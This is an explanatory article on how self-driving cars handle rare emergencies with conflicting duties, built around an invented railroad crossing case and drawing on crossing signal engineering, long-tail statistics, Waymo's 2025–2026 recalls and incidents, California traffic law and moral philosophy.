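# Rare emergencies in autonomous driving: conflicting duties and the railroad crossing case

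## The crossing case and how a self-driving car works

A self-driving car is a road vehicle driven by an automated driving system, the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, instead of by a human. Robotaxis, the most familiar kind, are taxis with nobody at the wheel, and they already carry paying passengers in several American cities. Almost all of their driving is routine, but occasionally one meets an emergency that no engineer listed in advance. Some of these emergencies involve conflicting duties, meaning two or more obligations that apply at once and that no available action can meet in full.

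The crossing case is an invented example. A robotaxi with two passengers rolls over a railroad track at walking pace. A pedestrian hurrying across at the same place collides with the front corner of the car and drops out of view. The car brakes to a stop with its rear half over the rails. A few seconds later, the red lights at the crossing begin to flash. A driver who has just hit someone should stop and stay there, but a driver stopped on a railroad track should get off it. Moving the car may crush or drag the pedestrian if they are under it, but staying may leave all three people in front of a train.

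What the car should do depends on where the pedestrian is (beside the car, on the bonnet or underneath), whether and when a train is coming, whether the passengers can get out, and whether the car has somewhere to go. An alert adult needs a few seconds to get out, while a sleeping rider or a small child in a car seat needs far longer. A queue ahead or a lowered gate behind limits where the car can go. The table gives the action that looks best to someone who knows all of these facts for certain, though no driver on the spot does.

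| Pedestrian | Train | Passengers | Way out | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing clear, beside the car | Lights flashing | Aboard | Clear ahead | Drive off the track at once, stop beyond it, call for help |
| Underneath | No lights, no train | Able to get out | Clear ahead | Hold still, let the passengers out, call the emergency services and the railroad |
| On the bonnet | Lights flashing | Aboard | Clear ahead | Creep off the track, because a fall at walking pace does less harm than a train |
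| Underneath | Lights flashing | Unable to get out | Clear both ways | Move slowly, in the direction that takes the wheels away from the person |
| Standing clear, beside the car | Lights flashing | Aboard | Queue ahead, lowered gate behind | Reverse through the gate |

With the person under the car and the lights flashing, what the car should do depends largely on whether the passengers can get out in time. If they can, only the pedestrian's safety is left to consider, and staying still helps the pedestrian only if the train stops short or never comes. If the passengers are stuck, staying still risks three lives.

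Part of this situation happened to a real car in San Diego on 16 November 2026. SicurAUTO.it's *Waymo impazzisce al passaggio a livello* describes a video taken by bystanders on a wet evening. A robotaxi from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stands between the lowered gates of a trolley crossing while the red lights flash. After some moments it reverses through the gate arm behind it and pulls clear as a train passes in the background. SicurAUTO.it reports that the car was empty. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* relays a station guard's account, obtained through a local television station, that two passengers got out as the gates came down. Both accounts could be true if the video starts after the passengers left. Nobody was hurt. The transit operator opened an investigation into why the car had stopped on the track. Within two days, local officials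 were calling for more say over driverless cars, as Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*.

The bystanders thought breaking the gate was the right choice, and it is hard to disagree, since nobody was behind the car. If someone had been there, the same manoeuvre could have killed them.

### Crossing equipment and warning time

Railroad crossings are already dangerous with human drivers. In *Automated Vehicles at Highway-Rail Grade Crossings*, a study for the Federal Railroad Administration, Neumeister, Polinori and Sanchez-Badillo (2018) report about 2,000 incidents a year at American crossings, with some 250 deaths and 950 injuries. They found no published research on how automated vehicles and crossings interact. They suggested that such vehicles should use several sources of information, perhaps including wireless messages from outside the car.

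Some crossings have only signs, and the driver has to look for the train. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) *Glossary* defines an active crossing as one with flashing lights, with or without gates, and the control equipment that switches them on. FHWA's *Chapter 2. Engineered Treatments* describes the usual trigger. Equipment at one end of a stretch of track puts a voltage across the two rails, and a relay at the other end detects it. A train's wheels and axles connect the rails and short the circuit, which trips the relay and starts the lights. A broken rail or a lost connection also trips the relay, so most failures make the lights flash when no train is there.

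Warning time is the time between the first flash and the train's arrival. The federal regulation, which FindLaw's *Activation of warning system* reproduces, requires at least 20 seconds for through trains in normal operation. FHWA advises adding one second for every 10 feet of crossing length beyond 35 feet, so a 65-foot crossing over several tracks would get 23 seconds. Gate arms may start down no sooner than three seconds after the lights begin flashing and must be level at least five seconds before the train arrives. With the minimum warning, the gates are therefore level within 15 seconds of the first flash.

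Twenty seconds is plenty of time to drive off a track. A car that pulls away very gently, at one metre per second squared, covers 10 metres in about four and a half seconds. In the crossing case, the car spends the time locating the pedestrian.

Even if the engineer sees the car and brakes the moment the lights come on, the train will still hit it. A loaded freight train at 55 miles an hour typically needs a mile or more to stop, and in 20 seconds it covers about 1,600 feet, less than a third of that.

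The lights are also not proof of whether a train is coming. For a car on the rails, flashing lights are strong evidence of a train, and dark ones are good evidence that there is none. The equipment at many crossings measures a train's speed and distance to give the same warning time for fast and slow trains, but it calculates this as the train enters the circuit, so a train that speeds up afterwards arrives early. Older equipment may give a very long warning for a slow freight train. FHWA cites research in which many drivers tried to drive around the gates once warnings ran past 40 or 50 seconds. eCFR's *Grade Crossing Safety*, the current text of Part 234 of the federal transport regulations, also defines two outright failures. A "false activation" is a warning that a malfunction sets off when it is safe to cross, and an "activation failure" is a warning of under 20 seconds or none at all.

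The space between gate and rail varies from site to site, and a car can be inside the gates and still out of the train's path. On 7 March 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped in that space. Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train* quotes the company as saying that the car stopped more than 2.5 metres (8.2 feet) short of the tracks. Texas advises drivers to stop 15 to 50 feet from the nearest rail. American rail cars overhang the rail by nearly a metre, so the gap between car and train was smaller, but the train passed without touching the car. In the crossing case, a move of three or four metres might be enough to take the car out of danger, and a short move is easier to make around an injured person than a long one. The way forward is also often open, since ordinary gates block only the lanes that enter a crossing, though four-quadrant gates block the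 exits as well.

FHWA notes that light-rail crossings usually detect trains with loops or contacts instead of the ordinary track circuit, because the rails carry the return current from the trains' motors. The 20-second minimum may not apply either, because eCFR exempts urban rapid transit that has no connection to the general railroad network. A light-rail train at street speed can stop within tens of metres, and its control centre may be able to hold it, as happened in Phoenix on 7 January 2026, when a Waymo car with a passenger aboard drove along a light-rail track and the passenger got out and fled. Landymore, in *Video Shows Passenger Bail From Waymo in Path of Oncoming Train*, quotes the transit agency as saying that staff went to the scene and that trains from the two directions exchanged passengers and turned back. According to NDTV's *Waymo Self-Driving Car With Passenger Inside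 Gets Stuck On Rail Track*, an employee had noticed the car at about 9 a.m. and the track was clear by 9:15. That is fast for a transit agency, but a fifteen-minute response would be too late if a freight train were 20 seconds away.

### The parts of an automated driving system

The traditional design is a pipeline that runs many times a second. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides it into perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception covers sensing and tracking.

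A self-driving car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and, on most robotaxis, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tracking software groups the raw measurements into objects and follows each one over time, estimating its position and speed. Prediction software then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner, which chooses the car's next movement, compares possible paths against those predictions, and control software turns the chosen path into steering, braking and power.

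The crossing case can cause a problem near the start of this chain. Most of a car's sensors look outward, and a person who falls below the line of the bonnet may vanish from all of them. The tracking software must then either keep an estimate of someone it can no longer detect or drop the track. If it drops the track, the planner treats the road as empty, and driving off the crossing appears to be the obvious choice. Yu and colleagues list this loss of information between modules as a basic weakness of the pipeline.

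In the Austin incident, the car was travelling at 22 miles an hour when the lights came on, and it began to slow about 13 metres before the gate, according to Newswav's *Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm*. To stop in that distance, it would have needed to brake at about 3.7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking but only around half of what tyres can manage on a dry road. Waymo said that stopping before the arm risked a collision from behind, according to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*. So the planner chose a gentler stop over the correct stopping place. Whether that was a good choice depends on how close the next vehicle was, which Waymo's published account doesn't include.

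Designs differ in who or what supplies the judgement. In a hand-written design, engineers specify the planner's behaviour as rules and numerical penalties. A written rule works well for treating a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, because there is one trigger that sensors can detect and one set response. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives this as standard behaviour for its cars. Engineers can read such rules and check them one by one. But according to Yu and colleagues, rules and exceptions multiply on open roads until the system becomes brittle and hard to extend.

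A learned driving system chooses its movements largely with a model trained on data, mostly recordings of driving. Engineers don't have to write a rule for each situation, but they also can't point to the line of code that governs a given one, and the model's behaviour is hard to foresee where training data are sparse. Some newer systems of this kind are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, can reason in words and output a driving path. Mixed designs are common. A learned model may do the perception and prediction for a hand-coded planner, or propose a path that hand-coded checks can reject.

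### What "driverless" means, and where it applies

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the person drives, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking. At Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but the person must watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the system does the driving under certain conditions, and the person must take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system does all the driving under set conditions and must also handle its own failures, normally by bringing the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. Level 5 is the same but without the set conditions.

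The crossing case is hard because robotaxis are Level 4. A Level 3 car on the rails could sound an alarm and hand control to the person behind the wheel. The two people in the robotaxi are passengers who may have no driving licence, no view of the front corner and no working controls.

The set conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the developer designed the system. Regulators approve the domain for some deployments. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that on 21 November 2025 California's motor vehicle department approved a larger domain for the company, which added San Diego and Sacramento among other areas. Operators can also shrink their own service. BGR reported that after the Austin incident, Waymo stopped using routes with similar crossings while it ran more tests. But a domain describes places and conditions, so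 even one that excludes some crossings can't rule out a pedestrian falling under the car at a crossing it allows.

### Edge cases, hazards, faults and disengagements

An edge case is a driving situation that the designers did not plan for or that the training data do not cover well. People often use the term more loosely for anything odd that goes wrong, but it is distinct from a hazard, a system fault and a disengagement. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as an oncoming train, and most hazards on the road are ordinary. A system fault is a part that does not work as designed, such as a dead camera or a software crash. In the crossing case, every part of the car may be working as designed. A disengagement is the end of automated driving, either because the system hands back control or because a person takes it. Test drivers frequently take control, often as a precaution in normal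 traffic.

The Phoenix incident shows how unclear the term "edge case" can be. Landymore quotes Andrew Maynard, who studies emerging technology at Arizona State University, calling it "exactly one of those edge cases". He may be right. NDTV noted that the light-rail track was less than a year old and that there was construction work nearby. But an operator can learn about a new public rail line months ahead. Calling the incident an edge case means that the system's preparation did not cover it, but leaves open whether it should have.

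An edge case does not have to involve anything strange. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo had already planned for traffic signals that had lost power. After the outage, it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross these intersections more decisively.

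## Why rare situations cannot all be listed in advance

Engineers can usually prepare for an edge case once somebody has thought of it, as Waymo did with dark traffic signals, but nobody can think of them all. People in the industry call this the long tail, though Liu and Feng (2022) point out in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the term has no clear definition. It can be defined as every kind of situation rarer than some threshold, such as once in a million miles. The long tail matters when these situations, taken together, are common enough that cars meet them regularly. For example, a thousand kinds that each occur once in ten million miles add up to one such situation every 10,000 miles, which is less than the average American drives in a year.

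Some situations are rare because they contain a rare object, such as a loose horse or a sofa in the fast lane. The perception software may have no label for the object, but the car can often cope because it doesn't need to identify an object to steer around it.

Other situations are rare combinations of common things. Pedestrians, rails, passengers and red lights are all part of ordinary city driving. In the crossing case, each affects how the car should respond to the others, so a system that handles each one well separately may still choose badly when they occur together.

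A conflict of duties can also be rare, even in an ordinary scene. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) describes a self-driving car with an out-of-control truck approaching from behind, where the only escape is through a red light. Whether running the light counts as correct depends on whom it endangers and on whether the specification forbids it outright. The paper concludes that engineers can't prove a car's driving correct, because the definition of "correct" would have to include every exception.

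The railroad crossing case involves a rare combination and a rare conflict of duties, but no rare object. More recordings of driving help with rare objects and rare combinations. For a conflict of duties, the recordings show what other drivers did, which may have been wrong.

### Counting scenes and miles

Suppose an engineer describes a scene by ten ordinary features, such as the weather, the light, the type of road and the position of the nearest pedestrian, each with five possible values. That gives 5^10, or 9,765,625, different scenes. Someone who spent one minute on each, day and night, would need more than 18 years. An eleventh feature raises the count to almost 49 million. Scenes also change, and if each of the ten-feature scenes can turn into any other, there are about 95 trillion sequences of two scenes.

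These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because many combinations are impossible and many others call for the same action. An engineer could try to cover only the features that interact. Ten features with five values each produce 1,125 pairs of values, which a test team can work through. But the right action in the crossing case depends on four features together (the pedestrian, the train, the passengers and the way out), and nobody knows in advance which of the 131,250 combinations of four values matter.

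A large fleet meets rare situations far more often than any single driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The fleet has since grown from 3,067 cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), to 4,488 in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If each car still drives as far as before, the fleet now covers about 2.9 million miles a week. That estimate is plausible, since it implies just under six miles a trip based on Waymo's own figure of over half a million trips a week, given in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

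At that mileage, the fleet meets a once-in-ten-million-miles situation about 15 times a year. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet one every 770 years on average. But rarer situations are slow to appear even for a fleet. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year and have about 2,000 crossing incidents, or one per 1.6 billion miles. With the same exposure as the average driver, Waymo's fleet would have one about every ten years. The crossing case also involves a person under the car, so it must be much rarer.

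### Estimating what remains unseen

A company can use its log of surprising events to estimate the probability that the next one will be of a kind not yet in the log. This probability is roughly N₁ divided by N, where N is the number of events in the log and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

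To see why, suppose we remove one event from the log. It would have been new to the rest only if it was the only one of its kind. Repeating this for each of the N events in turn gives N₁ new ones. So if a log has 1,000 surprises and 60 of them are the only ones of their kind, the next surprise has about a 6% chance of being of a new kind.

The estimate depends on how engineers sort situations into kinds. An engineer who files every blocked lane under one heading gets a smaller N₁ than one who separates cones from barrels. The estimate also assumes that the future resembles the past, which fails when a service opens in a snowy city or starts using freeways. It does not measure how dangerous the unseen kinds are.

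Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, argues that the tail of rare situations may be so heavy that fixing surprises one at a time barely lowers their rate. For example, two hypothetical fleets might each encounter a surprise every 100,000 miles on average. The first fleet's surprises are of 50 kinds, each of which occurs once in five million miles. After 100 million miles, the fleet has encountered each kind about 20 times, and its engineers can fix them all. The second fleet's surprises are of 50,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in five billion miles. After 100 million miles, it has also encountered about 1,000 surprises, but they are of about 990 different kinds. Fixing all 990 would lower the rate of surprises by only 2%, to one every 102,000 miles.

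The two fleets have equally long logs but very different Good-Turing estimates. The first log has practically no one-offs. In the second, about 98% of the surprises are one-offs, so the next surprise will almost certainly be of a kind not yet logged.

A real fleet probably encounters both common and very rare kinds of surprises. If each accounts for half of the total, fixes made over the first 100 million miles double the distance between surprises, while those made over the next 100 million increase it by about 2%, so early progress is a poor guide to later progress.

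Koopman's argument depends heavily on how many kinds of situation a single fix covers, and the arithmetic above assumes exactly one. A fix that teaches the car something general could remove thousands of kinds that nobody has met, as Yu and colleagues hope. In their example, a system sees a ball roll into the road, infers that a child may be running after it, and slows down before any child appears. Such a system wouldn't need a separate entry for every object that children chase. However, the arithmetic also optimistically assumes that every fix works and breaks nothing else.

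### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng, engineers at the University of Michigan, argue separately that safety-critical events are such a small share of driving data that a model learns little from them, even when the data set contains some. They call this the "curse of rarity" and distinguish it from the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in the number of scenes as features multiply.

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training software averages over many driving samples to estimate which change to the model would improve its results. Liu and Feng assume that, for safety, ordinary samples add only noise to this average. They compare the usual estimate with one that keeps the critical samples and sets the ordinary ones to zero. Both estimates are right on average, but if critical samples make up a share ρ of the data, the variance of the usual estimate is at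 least 1/ρ times that of the other. If one sample in a million is critical, the usual estimate needs at least a million times as many samples to reach the same precision.

This result depends on ordinary and critical samples producing corrections of similar size. Liu and Feng think this is especially true at the start of training, when the network's settings are still random. Once a model drives well in normal traffic, ordinary samples should produce smaller corrections, and the penalty should shrink.

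One remedy is to train only on the critical samples, which someone must first identify. Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone aren't enough, because the model also needs near misses. Most of the driving in a recorded crash may also be uninformative. In the crossing case, the useful part is probably the few seconds before the contact and the time until the car is off the track.

Rarity also causes problems for perception. A detector for people trapped under the car could catch every real case and raise a false alarm in only one of every 1,000 ordinary scenes. If a real case occurs once in a million scenes, the detector would still produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. A car that freezes at every alarm would sometimes freeze on a railroad track when nobody is under the car.

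Large fleets weaken the argument somewhat. Liu and Feng wrote in 2022 that Level 4 cars were not commercially available, and that a self-driving car as safe as a human driver would have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet now drives that far in about eight months, and it also records near misses.

Simulation can supply more examples of rare events. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, train a model to estimate how likely a dangerous event is within a given time, using data with a larger share of rare events at each stage of training. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* measures the shortest time to collision in a simulated run, rather than judging whether the car drove correctly, and estimates how often that time falls below a safe limit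 in normal traffic.

Such methods suit rare combinations, because a simulator can put a pedestrian on a crossing as easily as on a pavement. They have two weaknesses. First, Liu and Feng note that errors in modelling how other people behave carry over into both testing and training. Second, the results depend on the score used. In the crossing case the car has already hit someone, so the shortest time to collision is zero whether the car then stays or moves. A developer using that score alone could not determine which is better. However many versions of the conflict are simulated, someone still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

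### Waymo's recalls and the California freeway ban

Waymo's record in 2025 and 2026 is a test of how well it works to correct one category of problem at a time. A recall of self-driving cars is usually a software update or a limit on where the cars may go. Waymo describes each fault in a report to NHTSA, so the explanations below are largely the company's own.

The first of these recalls concerned school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo had also designed its cars to avoid blocking buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts the movements of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. In one case NHTSA investigated, the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and along its side, close to students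 getting off.

Stopped school buses are common. The fault was in how the software handled two duties, staying stopped for the children and keeping out of the bus's way, and engineers introduced it by changing a different part of the system. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made the update. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is looking into further incidents from 12 and 14 January 2026.

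In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is some evidence of improvement, but a citation requires a witness or a camera, and schools were closed for part of that time.

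The flood recall was different, because the car had detected the danger. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40-mile-an-hour road detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars. While it worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. CBS News reports that the company still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. Such restrictions can take effect within hours, but they don't improve the car's ability to judge water, and they depend on someone predicting where the water will be.

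Waymo has had the most trouble with freeway construction zones. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, describes 13 entries into closed zones the following spring. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The company stopped freeway driving again and said the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of it.

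Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June. The software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo began to resume freeway rides on 25 June.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. Rivers counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo narrowed its cars' operating limits on 6 November, that three more cars entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November, and that Waymo tightened the limits again over the next two days.

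On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 cars over a problem with closed freeway lanes, and by the end of the month it still had no permanent remedy.

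TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that construction zones are not rare because they are a daily feature of American freeways. Construction zones are common as a category, but some of their layouts can still be rare. Tiền Phong lists cones, patrol cars and work vehicles among the things that marked the closed lanes in the autumn cases. A fix that works for most layouts can still fail on an unusual one, and a fleet that drives millions of miles will encounter it.

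Under Koopman's argument, new kinds of surprise should keep appearing, but Waymo had repeated failures in categories it had already tried to correct. Some of these may be rare variations within a category, and some may be due to remedies that didn't work. We can't tell the two apart from incident counts without knowing how many school buses and construction zones the cars handled correctly. The fleet grew by almost half in a year, and freeway service expanded to Miami and Austin, so incidents could stay level while the rate per encounter fell. Recalls are also a biased sample, because Waymo doesn't file a second one for a category it fixed successfully. None of this shows that the cars are becoming more dangerous overall, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports a falling crash rate per million miles.

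Two of the filings show that a wrong order of priorities can cause failures in everyday scenes. In both cases, Waymo responded by changing the order, so that staying stopped for a school bus outranks clearing its path, and a construction zone gets more weight relative to other hazards. The new order could also fail, for instance if a closed lane is the only escape from a truck that can't stop.

A further recall from 19 November is more relevant to the crossing case. In May a Waymo car had stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and once they had cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain the officer's instruction while the officer was out of view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*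 reports that the company finished the software update on 6 November. A pedestrian who drops below the bonnet presents much the same problem. The update may help that pedestrian too if it changes how the software treats anything that passes out of sight, but not if it only makes the software retain hand signals.

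## What the law and ethics ask of the driver, and why the duties collide

Traffic law contains most of the duties in the crossing case, but legislators wrote each of them for ordinary situations. For example, a driver should stop after hitting someone on a city street and wait at a lowered gate. California is a good example of how such duties can conflict, because it has both a detailed Vehicle Code and new rules for driverless cars.

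### The duties in California law

Section 20001 of the California Vehicle Code requires a driver in an accident that injures someone else to "immediately stop the vehicle at the scene". A driver who doesn't stop can go to prison, for up to four years if the victim dies or suffers a permanent, serious injury. Section 20003 also requires the driver to give "reasonable assistance", which includes arranging transport to a hospital if the injured person plainly needs treatment or asks for it.

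Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CALCRIM No. 2140. Failure to Perform Duty Following Accident* (2025), the driver must find out what help the injured person needs and make a reasonable effort to see that they get it. Calling for help can be enough, and a robotaxi can do that even though it can't give first aid. These duties apply regardless of who caused the accident, and the driver can't leave just because bystanders are present.

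A driver who rolls ten metres off a live track before stopping has a good argument that he stopped immediately, even though the words "at the scene" seem to require the car to stay on the rails. Under the same instruction, stopping immediately means stopping "as soon as reasonably possible under the circumstances", and he can argue that this was the first reasonable place. The purpose of the law supports this argument. In *Ramos v. Pong* (2017), the California Court of Appeal quoted an earlier decision that the duty exists so that drivers don't leave injured people "in distress and danger" without medical care. A driver who stops just past the crossing and calls an ambulance hasn't abandoned anyone in this way.

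A prosecutor could reply by citing section 20002 of the Vehicle Code, which covers accidents that damage only property. It lets the driver go to the nearest place that won't block traffic or endanger other motorists. The section on injuries doesn't include that permission, so perhaps the legislature wanted those drivers to stay exactly where they were. More likely, it assumed that an injured person needs help where they are lying and didn't consider trains.

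The Vehicle Code does not fully spell out the duty to keep off the track. Section 22526 bars a driver from entering a rail crossing without "sufficient space on the other side", even on a green light. Section 22521 forbids parking on a track or within seven and a half feet of the nearest rail. Neither section plainly covers a driver who enters lawfully and then has to stop halfway because of an accident. That driver's duty to get clear comes mainly from the general duty not to expose other people to needless danger.

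The rule on gates, by contrast, is too broad. Section 22451 of the Vehicle Code forbids a driver to go "through, around, or under" a closed crossing gate. Legislators presumably had in mind drivers who try to beat the train, but the wording makes no exception for a car already between the gates, so read literally, it would forbid the San Diego robotaxi's escape.

Two more duties concern the people in danger. Under section 21954 of the Vehicle Code, a driver owes "due care for the safety of any pedestrian upon a roadway", even one who should have given way. Section 2100 of California's Civil Code requires anyone who carries people for reward to use "the utmost care and diligence" to carry them safely. In 2005 the California Supreme Court held that the operator of an amusement park ride could be such a carrier, so a taxi company that charges fares is very probably one too.

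These duties conflict less often than they seem to. If the pedestrian is standing clear and the car drives off the track, stops and calls for help, a court would probably find that it had met every duty on the list. The remaining conflict is between the two duties of care, when someone is under the car and the passengers can't get out.

The duty of "utmost" care requires a carrier to put more effort into protecting its passengers, with better brakes, closer inspection and more caution than an ordinary driver owes. It doesn't outrank the duty of "due" care for pedestrians or give a taxi permission to crush someone in order to make its passengers slightly safer.

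### The necessity defence

A driver who breaks a closed gate to escape a train has technically violated section 22451 and needs a defence. The usual one is necessity, which applies to someone who commits an offence to prevent a worse harm. The Judicial Council's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025) requires the defendant to show that each of six things is more likely true than not.

| What the defendant must show | In the crossing case |
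|---|---|
| An emergency threatened significant bodily harm or evil | Likely, with people on the rails and the lights flashing |
| There was no adequate legal alternative | Doubtful if the way ahead was open or everyone could have walked away |
| The act created no greater danger than it avoided | Easy for a gate with nobody behind it, hard with a person under the car |
| The defendant actually believed the act was necessary | Easy for a frightened human, unclear for software |
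| A reasonable person would have believed it too | A jury could judge this from the sensor records |
| The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency | Doubtful if the car stopped on the track for no good reason or hit the pedestrian through its own error |

The last requirement is a problem for a robotaxi company. Someone else's mistake might have forced a human driver onto the rails, but a driverless car usually gets there because of its own planning software. In San Diego, the transit operator is investigating why the car stopped on the track, and the answer could defeat this defence.

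It is also unclear who the defendant would be, because prosecutors can't charge software. In the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained that police couldn't ticket a driverless car for a moving violation because the ticket has to go to a licensed person. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the car's behaviour looked dangerous. The notice leads to a regulatory review rather than a trial, so the necessity defence doesn't formally apply.

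If a prosecutor did charge the company, its lawyers would have to show an actual belief that the act was necessary, but employees may not have known about this crossing at the time. The lawyers could point to the engineers, who believed months earlier that a car should break a gate to escape a train. They could also argue that the planner's estimate of the danger should count as the company's belief. It is unclear whether a California court would accept either argument. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)* describes a defence that would suit a company better, because courts analyse it "through an objective framework", but it applies only to federal crimes.

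In practice, an exception in the DMV's own rules matters more. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a full revision of those rules on 28 April. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must certify that its system is designed to obey the Vehicle Code "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of people in the car, other road users, or both. Because the exception applies to the design, engineers can rely on it before anything has happened. It doesn't require an emergency, and it doesn't exclude a car that caused the danger itself.

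The exception deals easily with the broken gate but is much less help with the pedestrian underneath. Driving off would make the passengers safer and holding still might make the pedestrian safer, so the wording could allow the car to depart from the code in either case. A company that relied on the exception would still have to decide whose safety to protect, and it would still face a civil claim from anyone its car injured, because the certificate concerns its permit.

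### Prima facie duties, open texture and contrary-to-duty obligations

Three ideas from moral philosophy are useful for conflicts like this. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British moral philosopher W. D. Ross described duties such as keeping promises, making amends and not injuring others as "prima facie" duties, which a person must carry out unless a weightier duty conflicts with them. Several can apply at once, and what the person should do depends on which weighs most in that situation. The outweighed duty doesn't disappear. Someone who breaks a promise in order to help at an accident still owes the person they promised an apology, and perhaps something more.

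In the crossing case, the passengers were promised a safe trip, and the pedestrian has a claim to amends and a claim not to be injured further. Ross thought the duty not to injure people was generally more binding than the duty to benefit them, which favours staying still while the train is only a possibility. If the car does move, the pedestrian is still owed every effort to limit the harm, such as moving slowly, choosing the safer direction and calling an ambulance at once. But Ross gave no procedure for weighing duties. He thought the final decision rested on a perception of the particular case, which gives little guidance to an engineer who has to build the system that makes that judgement.

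The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a rule's wording alone can't settle every case, because general words have "open texture", meaning that they apply clearly to familiar cases and unclearly to others. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly applies to a car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a toy car with an electric motor. Whoever wrote the rule didn't consider toy cars, so someone now has to decide in light of the rule's purpose. "At the scene" has the same problem. It clearly includes the spot where the car stopped and excludes the driver's home, but it is unclear whether it includes a point 15 metres past the gate.

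Lon Fuller, Hart's best-known critic, thought this conceded too little. He asked whether the ban on vehicles in the park would apply to a military truck that local people wanted to mount there as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but applying the ban without considering its purpose could still give the wrong result. The San Diego case supports his point. The gate was clearly closed and the car clearly went through it, but following the rule literally would have left the car in danger.

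A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies once someone has failed in another duty. For example, drivers should not hit people, but a driver who has hit someone should stop and help. Drivers should also not stop on a railroad track, but a driver who has done so should move off it. The crossing case is hard largely because both of these contrary-to-duty obligations apply at once. The collision that triggers the duty in section 20001 may not be anyone's fault.

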